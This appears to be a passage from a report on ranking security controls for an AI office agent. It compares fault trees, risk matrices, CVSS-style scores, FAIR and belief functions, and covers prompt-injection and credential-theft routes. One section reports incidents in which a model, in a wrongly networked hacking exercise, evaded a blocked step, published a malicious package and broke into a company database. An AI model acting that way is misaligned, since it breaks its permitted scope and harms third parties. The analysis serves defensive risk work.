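At its central estimates, the office firm should buy recipient checks and short-lived credentials and leave out the resistant model. The decision to leave out the model is close, because with the other two controls in place it saves about $34,000 a year and costs $40,000. Its saving is proportional to M, so it would pay for itself if M were above 0.117 rather than at the central estimate of 0.1.

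Suppose the firm could learn M exactly. If its curve for M has an average of 0.1 and an error factor of 4.5, there is a 26% chance that M is above the break-even value of 0.117. In those cases, the firm would buy the model and gain about $3,400 for every 0.01 that M is above break-even. In the other 74%, it would do what it already planned and gain nothing. Averaged over all cases, the gain is about $10,000 a year, so the firm should pay at most that much to learn M exactly if the estimate will be useful for one year. A real test is worth less because it gives imperfect knowledge of M.

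Repeating the calculation for other inputs, one at a time, gives very different amounts:

| Input | The choice changes if the true value is | Chance of this | Yearly value of knowing it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: obedience to hostile text | above 0.12 | 26% | $10,000 |
| F: filter failure | above 0.35 | 29% | $5,000 |
| K: stolen credentials | below 0.016 | 21% | $1,000 |
| E: addressing error | below 0.05 or above 0.64 | 7% | under $1,000 |

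E ranks last, although it contributes far more than M to the uncertainty about a leak. Recipient checks are cheap enough to be worth buying at almost any plausible E, so the firm can decide to buy them without knowing E accurately. The uncertainty about M, however, affects a close decision.

By the same reasoning, the firm doesn't need to measure its reviewer's skill before deciding on approval. With recipient checks and short-lived credentials in place, even an employee who caught every dangerous message would save only about $87,000 a year, less than the $120,000 that approval costs. Planting dummy messages would be worthwhile if the firm already had a reviewer, or if a leak would cost it much more than $3 million.

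These priorities would change if the firm had to prove that its chance of a leak was below some limit. The uncertainty about E would then matter most, because it has the largest effect on the total. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that setting or enforcing a threshold may require cautious upper estimates, while a rough indication of direction may be enough to decide which controls to prioritize.

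## Do scores and risk matrices rank controls as well as probabilities do?

Many organisations choose controls without estimating probabilities. They rate each risk's likelihood and severity on short scales, such as low, moderate and high, and look up the two ratings in a grid called a risk matrix. Each cell has a priority, usually shown as a colour. A likely and severe leak falls in a red cell, which means it needs immediate action, while an unlikely and minor one falls in a green cell, where the usual safeguards are enough.

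Risk matrices are familiar and quick to use. Staff from different professions can fill one in together in an afternoon, and managers can read it at a glance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, list the World Health Organization among the method's users and quote an international standard that gives "rapid ranking of risks into different significance levels" as an advantage.

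A defender of the matrix can add that its grades are meant to be rough. The office firm's 90% range for E, the yearly chance of an addressing error, is 0.05 to 0.5, so "moderate" may describe what the firm knows better than 0.2 does. If the causes of a leak differed in size by factors of a hundred, three grades would be enough to find the big ones. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, calls the matrix flawed but agrees that teams can waste time on numbers. It advises them to stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and instead to map accident scenarios and check the critical controls.

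The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) says that simple linear scoring models can outperform intuition once someone has checked their predictions against reality, but that users of common risk scores often skip this check.

### Different risks in the same cell

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell.

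This matters even more for controls, because a control has no visible effect unless it moves a risk into another cell. Suppose the office firm defines "low" as a yearly chance below 10%. Its 9.1% chance of a leak is already low, and would still be low if buying all four controls cut it to 1.0%. The matrix would therefore show no benefit from recipient checks, even though they would save the firm a net $96,000 a year. If the boundary were 4.5% instead, human approval would move the leak from moderate to low by cutting its chance to 4.4%, but recipient checks, which cut it to 4.9%, would still appear to have no effect.

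Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe risks tend to be rare and mild ones common. For example, suppose a yearly chance of 50% or more is rated high, as is a loss of $500,000 or more, and anything lower is rated low. A risk gets low priority if both ratings are low, medium priority if one is high, and high priority if both are high.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Priority | Expected yearly loss |
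|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| B | 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| C | 45% | $300,000 | Low | $135,000 |
| D | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

The matrix rates A and D medium and B and C low, although B and C each have at least twice the expected loss of A or D. It gets all four comparisons between a medium and a low risk wrong, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right. The four risks follow the pattern in Cox's proof, in which likelihood falls in a straight line as severity rises. On this line, every medium risk has an expected loss below $125,000, and every low risk has one above that.

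Such patterns are probably common. As Vatanpour and colleagues point out, organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. An office agent is also likely to send one customer's invoice to the wrong person more often than it exposes the whole customer database.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by placing twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood in a matrix, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, though the risks it rated low differed by as much as a thousandfold. It rated smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added invented cases based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these cases, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.50, rated medium, while a real virus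 with an estimated value of 10 rated low.

The researchers concluded that organisations shouldn't abandon the matrix entirely but should use it only to inform decisions. Their result is encouraging, but it comes from only twelve infections, whose severity they had to judge themselves. They also used tenfold steps on both scales, so cells on the same diagonal had similar expected harm. A matrix with less regular steps might have done worse.

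### Ranks are not quantities

The priorities also depend on who does the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that ratings can vary significantly between raters. In 2013, David Ball and John Watt reported that people gave vastly different ratings to the same leisure and travel hazards, even after long reflection.

Some of the variation comes from ambiguous scales. The criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service define the top frequency level in two ways, as an event that "will undoubtedly happen" and as a frequency above 0.1. An addressing error with a yearly chance of 20% meets the second definition but not the first, so two raters who agree on its probability could still put it in different levels.

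Many organisations also number the grades from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity. This treats a rank of 4 as twice a rank of 2, although it only means that the grade is higher. Suppose each step up either scale represents a tenfold increase. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 then scores 6, while one with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5. Yet the second risk has ten times the expected loss, because it is one step less likely and two steps more severe. Adding the ranks would order these two risks correctly, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. But addition works only if the steps on both scales represent the same ratio.

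Multiplied ranks also misstate the value of controls. A control that makes a risk ten times less likely removes 90% of its expected loss. If that lowers its likelihood rank by one, a risk with likelihood 5 and severity 5 falls from a score of 25 to 20, a 20% drop. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 5 falls from 10 to 5, a 50% drop. The control looks much more effective in the second case, although it removes the same share of expected loss in both.

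### Bands with stated limits

Analysts can make grades less ambiguous while keeping them simple by giving each grade a range of probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) does this for societal risks from AI. Its highest likelihood level covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and most lower levels continue in tenfold steps. The severity levels also have numerical limits, from one death or $10 million in damage at the lowest level to 500 million deaths or more at the highest.

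Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands avoid false precision about unprecedented events. Their assessors break a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and record their evidence and assumptions, rather than simply picking a band for the whole scenario.

Whether a tenfold band is wide enough depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the best guess is in the middle of a band on a logarithmic scale and the uncertainty is lognormal. The true value then has a 92% chance of being inside the band if the error factor is 3, but only a 59% chance if it is 10. If the guess is near a boundary, the true value is about as likely to be in the next band.

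If the bands are correct, a probability in a higher band is always larger than one in a lower band, but it may be barely larger or almost a hundred times larger. Expected loss is harder to rank because, when likelihood and loss both come in tenfold bands, expected losses within a single cell can differ by a factor of a hundred. Two cells are certain to be in the right order only if the sums of their likelihood and loss ranks differ by at least two.

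For the office agent, a tenfold band is too wide to show the effect of any single control. The chance of a leak starts between 1% and 10% and stays in that band whichever control is added. The best-value pair, recipient checks and short-lived credentials, lowers it to 3.3%, which is still in the same band. All four controls together lower it to 0.99%, just inside the next band down.

Bands would be more useful if the firm applied them to each route to a leak and separately estimated what share of that route's leaks a control removes. Suppose approval removes two-thirds of leaks by email, and short-lived credentials remove four-fifths of leaks through stolen credentials. If the firm knows only that each route has a 1% to 10% chance of causing a leak, approval would lower the chance of a leak by 0.7 to 6.7 percentage points and short-lived credentials by 0.8 to 8, so the firm can't tell which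 is better. If the stolen-credentials route were one band lower, at 0.1% to 1%, short-lived credentials would lower the chance by only 0.08 to 0.8 points, and approval would almost certainly be better. Tenfold bands can therefore rank controls like these when their routes differ greatly in likelihood, but not when both routes fall in the same band.

A matrix that uses bands can lose more information. Wisakanto and colleagues convert each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. A globally catastrophic outcome gets a 9 in either of the top two likelihood bands, so a control that cut its probability from 1 in 2 to 1 in 50 would leave the level at 9. When several scenarios involve the same part of a system, their summary reports only the highest level. This stops minor risks from diluting a serious one, but it hides the benefit of controlling any scenario except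 the worst.

### MATRA's highest and lowest grades

Van hamme and colleagues used three grades throughout their assessment of the OpenClaw assistant. For each way of attacking the agent, they graded the attacker's ability relative to the skill required, and the chance that the attack would succeed against existing controls. They then used a lookup table to combine the two grades into a likelihood. For accidents, they graded the chance of the error instead of the attacker's ability.

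To combine the grades, they took the highest where an attacker had a choice of methods and the lowest where several things all had to succeed. They then looked up likelihood and impact in a matrix with scores from 1 to 9, which are the products of ranks from 1 to 3. These are the results for three of their scenarios:

| Scenario | Control | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' records | Container with no network access | 9 | 9 |
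| A customer steals other customers' records | List of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious links | 9 | 3 |
| A competitor overloads the database | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| The agent corrupts bookings by mistake | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

The recipient list with link removal and the query limits tie for the largest fall in score, at six points each. We can't tell from the scores which of the two prevents more harm, and a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean a control prevents two-thirds of incidents. The scores also leave out how much less useful a control makes the agent. In the third scenario, read-only access would have stopped the agent from cancelling unpaid bookings, which the developer had asked it to do.

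Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the best controls limit what the agent can do rather than try to detect hostile instructions. They reach this conclusion partly because they kept the likelihood of a successful injection at "high" in every configuration, so the overall likelihood could fall only if something else became harder for the attacker. An analyst who gave a resistant model or a good detector a "low" for injection would get the same score of 3 without restricting the agent's tools.

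The office example shows how the combining rule affects the ranking of controls. The table applies it directly to the firm's six probabilities, taking the highest value at each OR gate and the lowest at each AND gate:

| Control | Chance of a leak | Result of the highest-and-lowest rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 20% |
| Human approval | 4.4% | 10% |
| Recipient checks | 4.9% | 10% |
| Short-lived credentials | 7.6% | 20% |
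| Resistant model | 8.1% | 20% |

The rule identifies the two controls that prevent the most leaks, but gives the other two no value. Once the firm has recipient checks, the rule wrongly favours the resistant model as the next purchase, because it cuts the result from 10% to 5% while short-lived credentials don't change it. In the fault tree, short-lived credentials reduce the chance of a leak from 4.9% to 3.3%, while the resistant model reduces it only to 3.7% and costs $25,000 a year more.

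Taking the highest probability at OR gates and the lowest at AND gates is correct only if the failures are completely linked. Otherwise, this rule undervalues a second safeguard at an AND gate and understates the risk at an OR gate. For example, ten independent attack routes that each succeed 10% of the time give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but the rule gives 10%.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes exist. They recommend also looking at all feasible attacks, which would reveal controls that close a route other than the easiest. They chose coarse grades to limit the effect of subjective judgement, and a reader can check every grade in the tree. But the rule for combining grades relies on a strong assumption about how failures are linked, and finer grades would not remove it.

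### A medical assistant scored with CVSS

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* uses finer scores for an imagined medical assistant that answers questions and retrieves patient records. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The researchers matched each attack step with a similar published flaw and calculated how easy it would be to exploit:

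Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are numerical weights for the attacker's access, the attack's complexity, the privileges required and whether a user has to act. The easiest attacks score 3.89. The researchers then combined steps using the same highest-and-lowest rule as MATRA and added a score for the impact of the attacker's goal.

Of the 15 main branches in their three attack trees, 13 ended with the same score, 7.5. They explain that they chose easily reachable systems and gave every goal a high impact in one dimension. They consider changes in the score more useful than its level, and rely on the trees to show where each attack could be stopped. The scores after treatment do vary, as these results for prompt injection show:

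| Measures | Exploitability | Final score | Cost level (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Clean and structure the prompts | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden every way into the prompt channel | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden every way in, clean the prompts and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Hardening every way in ranks first, and adding human approval to it doesn't lower the score. The researchers see this as a way to avoid duplicating protection. It would be a poor reason to reject approval, because under the highest-and-lowest rule, making the second step of an attack harder doesn't lower the score while the first remains the harder of the two. If an attacker had a 20% chance of getting in and then a 30% chance of a successful injection, halving the second chance would halve the number of successful attacks, but the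 score would fall only from 20% to 15%.

For attacks on the component that assigns tasks, three sets of measures tie at 5.3: hardening the ways in, restricting what the component can do, and both together. Again, the scores can't show whether the combination is worth its cost.

The individual weights are coarse too. Any control that raises an attack's complexity from "low" to "high" multiplies exploitability by 0.57, whether it stops half of attacks or 99%. The researchers also exclude alerts, logs and later audits from the calculation, since these don't make an attack harder to carry out. They treat such measures as useful additions, but an organisation that ranked controls by score alone would never choose one. Yet in the office example, halving D, the chance that a credential theft goes unnoticed, would prevent about as many leaks as switching to the resistant model.

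### The AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which extends CVSS to agents. Version 0.8 came out for community review in March 2026, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*.

An AIVSS score starts with the ordinary CVSS rating of a flaw. The user adds an agentic risk score, which is based on ten factors that could make the flaw more dangerous in an agent. *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, by the security company Lakera, gives autonomy and memory as examples. A threat multiplier and a mitigation factor then adjust the result.

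These additions address a gap, because the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts without approval than in a program that only displays text. But a score with more factors is still not a probability. OWASP's guide includes a caveat about the difference between ordinal scales, which give only an order, and interval scales, where equal steps mean equal amounts.

AIVSS also ranks risks rather than controls. The guide lists ten risks in order of severity as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and access control violations second. For the office agent, this list could suggest where to look for a control, but reducing the most severe risk may cost much more than reducing a lesser one. An organisation can use the mitigation factor to compare a flaw's score before and after a control, but it would still need to know how many leaks the change in score represents to weigh the control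 against its cost.

### FAIR and losses in money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known method for expressing cyber risk in money. Security executive Jack Jones devised it, and the Open Group, an industry body, publishes a version as a standard. An analyst using FAIR estimates how often losses will occur and how much each will cost.

The frequency of losses is the number of times a year that a threat acts, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If either is hard to estimate directly, the analyst can break it down. The number of threat actions depends on how often an attacker comes into contact with the system and how likely the attacker is to act. The chance of success depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the defences. To estimate the cost of a loss, the analyst separates direct losses, such as repairs and lost working time, from losses caused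 by other people's reactions, such as fines and departing customers.

Analysts usually enter ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, much as SaferAI does in its cyberattack models. They estimate a control's value by rerunning the simulation with changed inputs.

For the office agent's own addressing errors, a yearly chance of 20% corresponds to about 0.22 errors a year. If the filter misses 30% of them and each leak costs $3 million, the expected loss is about $200,000 a year. Human approval would reduce it to $67,000 and recipient checks to $46,000. A separate scenario would cover hostile text, which approval also guards against but recipient checks do not. Unlike a matrix, this calculation shows in dollars how much the controls differ, so the firm can compare that difference with their prices.

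FAIR doesn't solve the problem of uncertain inputs, and multiplying averages can rank risks wrongly. Suppose that in half of all years a firm faces ten attacks with a 50% chance of success each, and in the other half it faces two attacks with a 10% chance each. The average is 2.6 successful attacks a year. An analyst who multiplied the average number of attacks, six, by the average chance of success, 30%, would get only 1.8. The firm would wrongly rank this risk below another with a steady 2.1 successful attacks a year. The analyst can fix this by sampling the two inputs jointly in the simulation, but only if they know the inputs are linked.

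There is little evidence that FAIR leads to better decisions. Its supporters rely mainly on case studies and the logic of the method, not on trials that compare firms using FAIR with similar firms using a matrix. Such trials would be difficult because serious breaches are rare and firms differ in many other ways. The evidence for matrices is no better. Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve risk management decisions, despite their wide use and their place in national and international standards.

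FAIR does let users check some of its inputs without waiting for a serious loss. If 60 of 100 realistic dummy messages got past the office firm's filter, the estimate of 30% would be wrong, and the firm could correct it. The firm could not test a rating of "moderately effective" as precisely unless it had already said what percentages "moderately" covers.

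## What if the attacker adapts, or the model leaves something out?

The office firm can correct its estimate for the filter by sending dummy messages through it. But tests like this wouldn't show that attackers will change their plans once the firm buys a control, or that data can leak by a route missing from the tree. Either problem can make a control's calculated value wrong even if all six probabilities are right.

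### Attackers who switch routes

Cox, the critic of risk matrices, raised the problem of adapting attackers in 2008, when he objected to a formula that US officials used to rank terrorism risks. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage it would do, and it treats the chance of an attack as a fixed input. But terrorists choose a target after looking at its defences, so protecting one target makes an attack on another more likely.

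The same thing could happen to the office agent. The resistant model lowers M from 0.1 to 0.02, so in 4% of years it defeats attackers who would otherwise have fooled the agent. Suppose half of these attackers steal the agent's credentials instead. K then rises from 0.05 to about 0.07, and the resistant model reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.9. If more than about two-thirds of them switched, buying the resistant model would make a leak more likely. Attackers who switch face a weaker defence, because the filter stops 70% of the messages a fooled agent sends, whereas the firm notices only 60% of thefts in time.

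This case is pessimistic because it assumes that everyone who tries to steal the credentials succeeds. If only half succeeded, the model would still cut 0.6 points.

Other controls lose much less. Recipient checks keep their full 4.2 points because they prevent the agent's own mistakes, which involve no attacker who could adapt. Short-lived credentials keep almost all of their 1.5 points even if half of the thieves they stop switch to sending hostile emails, since only 3% of those emails get past both the agent and the filter. An analyst who ignores adaptation will therefore tend to overvalue controls that block attacks with easier alternatives.

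The usual remedy is to model the attacker's choice. In game theory, the simplest version has the defender move first. The attacker then sees the defences and picks the route most likely to work. Suppose one determined attacker can send the office hostile text or try to steal its credentials, and an attempted theft yields working credentials 5% of the time:

| Controls | Success by hostile text | Success by theft | Attacker's best chance |
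|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Resistant model | 0.6% | 2% | 2% |
| Short-lived credentials | 3% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Both | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Short-lived credentials alone don't help against this attacker, who wasn't going to use the route they protect. But adding them to the resistant model cuts the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 0.6%. With attackers who switch half the time, the two controls together cut the chance by 2.3 percentage points, while their separate reductions add up to 1.7. So once attackers respond, controls on different attack routes can lower the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, even though they hardly affect one another in the ordinary tree.

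MATRA's highest-grade rule is a rough version of the same model, so closing one of OpenClaw's three ways out didn't lower its risk rating.

The two attacker models give different answers about which control to buy first, and the firm has little evidence to choose between them. Someone who sends the same hostile email to ten thousand companies will probably not study one company's defences, but a competitor who wants this firm's customer list might. The firm can run both versions to see whether its decision changes, and it would still buy recipient checks first.

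An agent can also look for another route by itself. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic analysed, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It first tried to find payment credentials and cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

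### The branch that was missing

That incident also illustrates the second problem. Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise that its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The same outside partner had built the exercises behind all four incidents, and the same kind of mistake affected each.

A fault tree for these exercises would probably have included an event such as "the model breaks out of its isolated environment". Even a perfect estimate of that event's probability would not have accounted for the incidents, because the environment was not isolated. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not anticipate the situation. None had combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with an exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

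The earliest incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 sabotaging powerful organisations as "very low but not negligible". A search of about 141,000 transcripts in July uncovered three other incidents but missed this one. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

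In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Its August risk report analyses eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the analysis still pointed to a very low risk, and Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution.

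The blogger agrees with the higher rating but disputes the report's claim that its list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic prepared specifically for those eight threats, so its success against them is weak evidence of how it would handle an unexpected one. The exercises support this criticism, since a developer that expected its monitoring to catch serious misbehaviour had overlooked months-old intrusions. Raising the rating above what the analysis supported was still a sensible response to an incomplete list, but nobody can use a rating of "low" to compare controls.

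A tree can also include the right safeguard but leave out the chance that it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a lapse, which lasted eleven months. For the office agent, the estimate of 0.3 for F assumes the filter is running. If it were off for a tenth of the year, F would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37. The same outage would matter far more for a better filter, raising the share of dangerous messages it misses from 1% to 10.9%.

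### A term for unlisted causes

The firm can make its ignorance explicit by adding one more input. Let U be the chance that data leaks during the year by some route the tree doesn't contain. It joins the other routes at the top OR gate:

P = 1 − (1 − chance of a leak by a listed route) × (1 − U)

If U is 10%, the chance of a leak doubles from 9.1% to about 18%. But if none of the controls affects U, the formula multiplies every control's risk reduction by the same 0.9. The reduction from approval falls from 4.7 percentage points to 4.2, from recipient checks from 4.2 to 3.8, from short-lived credentials from 1.5 to 1.3, and from the resistant model from 0.9 to 0.8. The order stays the same however large U is, so an incomplete tree can be badly wrong about the total chance of a leak and still rank these four controls correctly.

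The order can change when one control also protects against causes that nobody has listed. Containment is the obvious candidate. Suppose the firm could limit the agent to the files of the customer it is answering and close every network connection except the one to the mail server. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that this halves U and does nothing about the three listed routes. Containment then prevents more leaks than each of the other controls once U passes these values:

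| Control | Containment is better if U is above |
|---|---|
| Resistant model | 2.0% |
| Short-lived credentials | 3.2% |
| Recipient checks | 8.4% |
| Human approval | 9.4% |

So containment overtakes the best control on the list only when the unlisted causes are about as likely as all the listed ones together. U would have to be even higher for containment to overtake approval if the employee also caught some unlisted leaks, which seems likely when those leaks are sent as messages.

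The 2026 incidents suggest why containment deserves this extra credit. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so better training cut that rate by more than half in that test. Anthropic judges that isolating the exercises as intended would have prevented all four incidents, and isolation would not have required anyone to predict how the models would reason.

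Containment doesn't help when someone gives the model outside access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions in that test too.

U may be the worst guess in the model, and an analyst who likes containment can justify it by choosing a large enough U. The firm can partly check U against past incidents. Suppose it collects ten leaks from similar agents, and three fit none of its tree's routes. Unlisted causes would then be three-sevenths as likely as listed ones, which puts U at about 3.9%. At that value, containment would beat short-lived credentials and the resistant model but not the other two controls.

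But ten cases are too few to estimate U precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the unlisted share runs from about 7% to 65%, so U could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, a range that covers every value in the table. The firm should therefore report the break-even values alongside its own estimate of U, so that a reader who distrusts the estimate can see what follows from a different one.

### When an estimate expires

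Even a complete tree describes only the agent the firm had when it made the estimates. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating was still very low on July 24, when Anthropic released Opus 5, but three weeks later it had risen to "low". The change came partly from new models and partly from new evidence about old ones, so even a firm that never upgraded its agent would have had reason to revisit its estimates.

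Tests can also become less informative as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident about its strongest internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once every new model gets a nearly perfect score, an unchanged score is no evidence that the risk is unchanged. Jackson and colleagues see a similar weakness in existing methods for cyber risk, which were designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities.

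Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with new evaluations, incidents and the results of staged attacks. For the office firm, that could mean these rules:

| What happens | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new version of the language model | M and E |
| The agent gets a new tool, mailbox or set of files | The tree's routes, then I and D |
| The filter changes or stops running | F |
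| Any firm reports a leak that fits none of the tree's routes | The routes and U |
| A test result falls outside an input's 90% range | That input, and others from the same estimator |

Most of these events won't change what the firm should buy, and the break-even values show which ones could. For example, the firm would add the resistant model if M exceeded 0.12 or F exceeded 0.35. It wouldn't need to act if a new release raised M from 0.1 to 0.11. If it discovered that the filter had been off for five weeks, F would be about 0.37 and the resistant model would be worth its $40,000, though an alarm that sounds when the filter stops might be a cheaper remedy. The firm also needs regular reviews, perhaps every six months, because some changes in what attackers do won't trigger any of these rules.

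### Reactors and rockets

Nuclear engineers faced the same objections in the 1970s. In 1978 a group of outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US nuclear regulator. The group couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in those probabilities. But it endorsed the study's method of fault trees and event trees and wanted the regulator to use it more. The regulator withdrew its confidence in the study's overall risk figure in January 1979.

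Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread the situation and cut off cooling water. The reactor core partly melted. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which safety rules had mainly focused on. Its ranking of risks was useful even though its totals were doubtful. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the nuclear industry began to use probabilistic risk assessment after the accident.

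NASA did the opposite. Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and it was unacceptably low. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that this result discouraged NASA from using quantified risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on qualitative methods, mainly listing the ways each part could fail and the effects of each failure.

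The Apollo figure was probably too pessimistic. Six of the seven missions sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven crews returned. But when NASA abandoned the calculation, it lost a way to find dangerous combinations of failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that scenarios made of several likely, almost harmless events are often worse for safety than a single rare disaster. These scenarios are easy to miss when failures are considered one at a time.

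These histories support using rough probabilities to find weak points, but they are only two cases, and neither shows how much the method improved safety. Both also involve machines whose parts engineers had designed and could list. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment requires specifying most failures in advance, which isn't possible for AI systems working in open-ended environments. U therefore deserves more weight for an agent than for a mechanical part such as a valve.

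In all five older industries that Touzet and colleagues compared, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators or firms combined probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee about how a language model will behave. A firm can come closer to one through the systems around the model, for example by never giving the agent's account access to payroll files.

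### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects to expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. He imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A person asked for a single probability might say one in three, because a third of the visible sides have a star. The minimum, the maximum and this estimate are all reasonable answers to different questions.

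Lohn calls the first number Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The second is Plausibility, which is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. An expert can express both with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I, not to be confused with the office tree's hostile text). The formulas are:

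- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and ignorance is 3/6. Two people can give the same probability for very different reasons. Suppose two analysts both put the office's chance of an unlisted leak at 9%. One has studied the system closely and gives C = 0.09, N = 0.91 and no ignorance. The other has hardly looked at it and gives C = 0.02, N = 0.20 and ignorance of 0.78. The first analyst's Belief and Plausibility are both 9%, while the second's are 2% and 80%.

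Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and shows that the result depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%. It also depends on the rule for combining them. Dempster's rule spreads any conflict between the experts over the other categories in proportion, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance:

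| Treatment of the experts' remaining confidence | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty that no catastrophe will occur | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All certainty that no catastrophe will occur | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

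The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. When the experts have read the same articles, Lohn uses a different method that works more like averaging, and the Belief for the two unreliable experts falls to 5.2%. He calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and admits that the new numbers may be no more accurate than probabilities.

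Plausibility would also be a poor basis for ranking risks, because the least-studied risks score highest. An imaginary threat with no evidence for or against it has a Plausibility of 100%, and its probability is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Lohn writes mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, for which there is no record of past cases. He accepts that probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are common enough for statistics and have steps that analysts can trace. Most of the office tree is closer to cyber intrusions. The exception is U, where asking separately about evidence and ignorance would help most.

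### Controls that do tolerably well in every case

When nobody trusts the probabilities, an alternative is to list several possible situations and look for controls that give acceptable results in all of them. Recipient checks do well by this standard. They prevent accidents whatever the attackers do, and even if U were 15%, they would save about $107,000 a year for $30,000. They also come first in a probabilistic ranking.

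The two approaches can disagree about containment. Suppose the firm already has recipient checks and short-lived credentials, and containment would cost another $50,000 a year. The table gives the yearly cost of the controls plus the expected loss for three values of U:

| Controls | U = 0 | U = 2% | U = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient checks and short-lived credentials | $144,000 | $202,000 | $580,000 |
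| The same, with containment | $194,000 | $223,000 | $412,000 |

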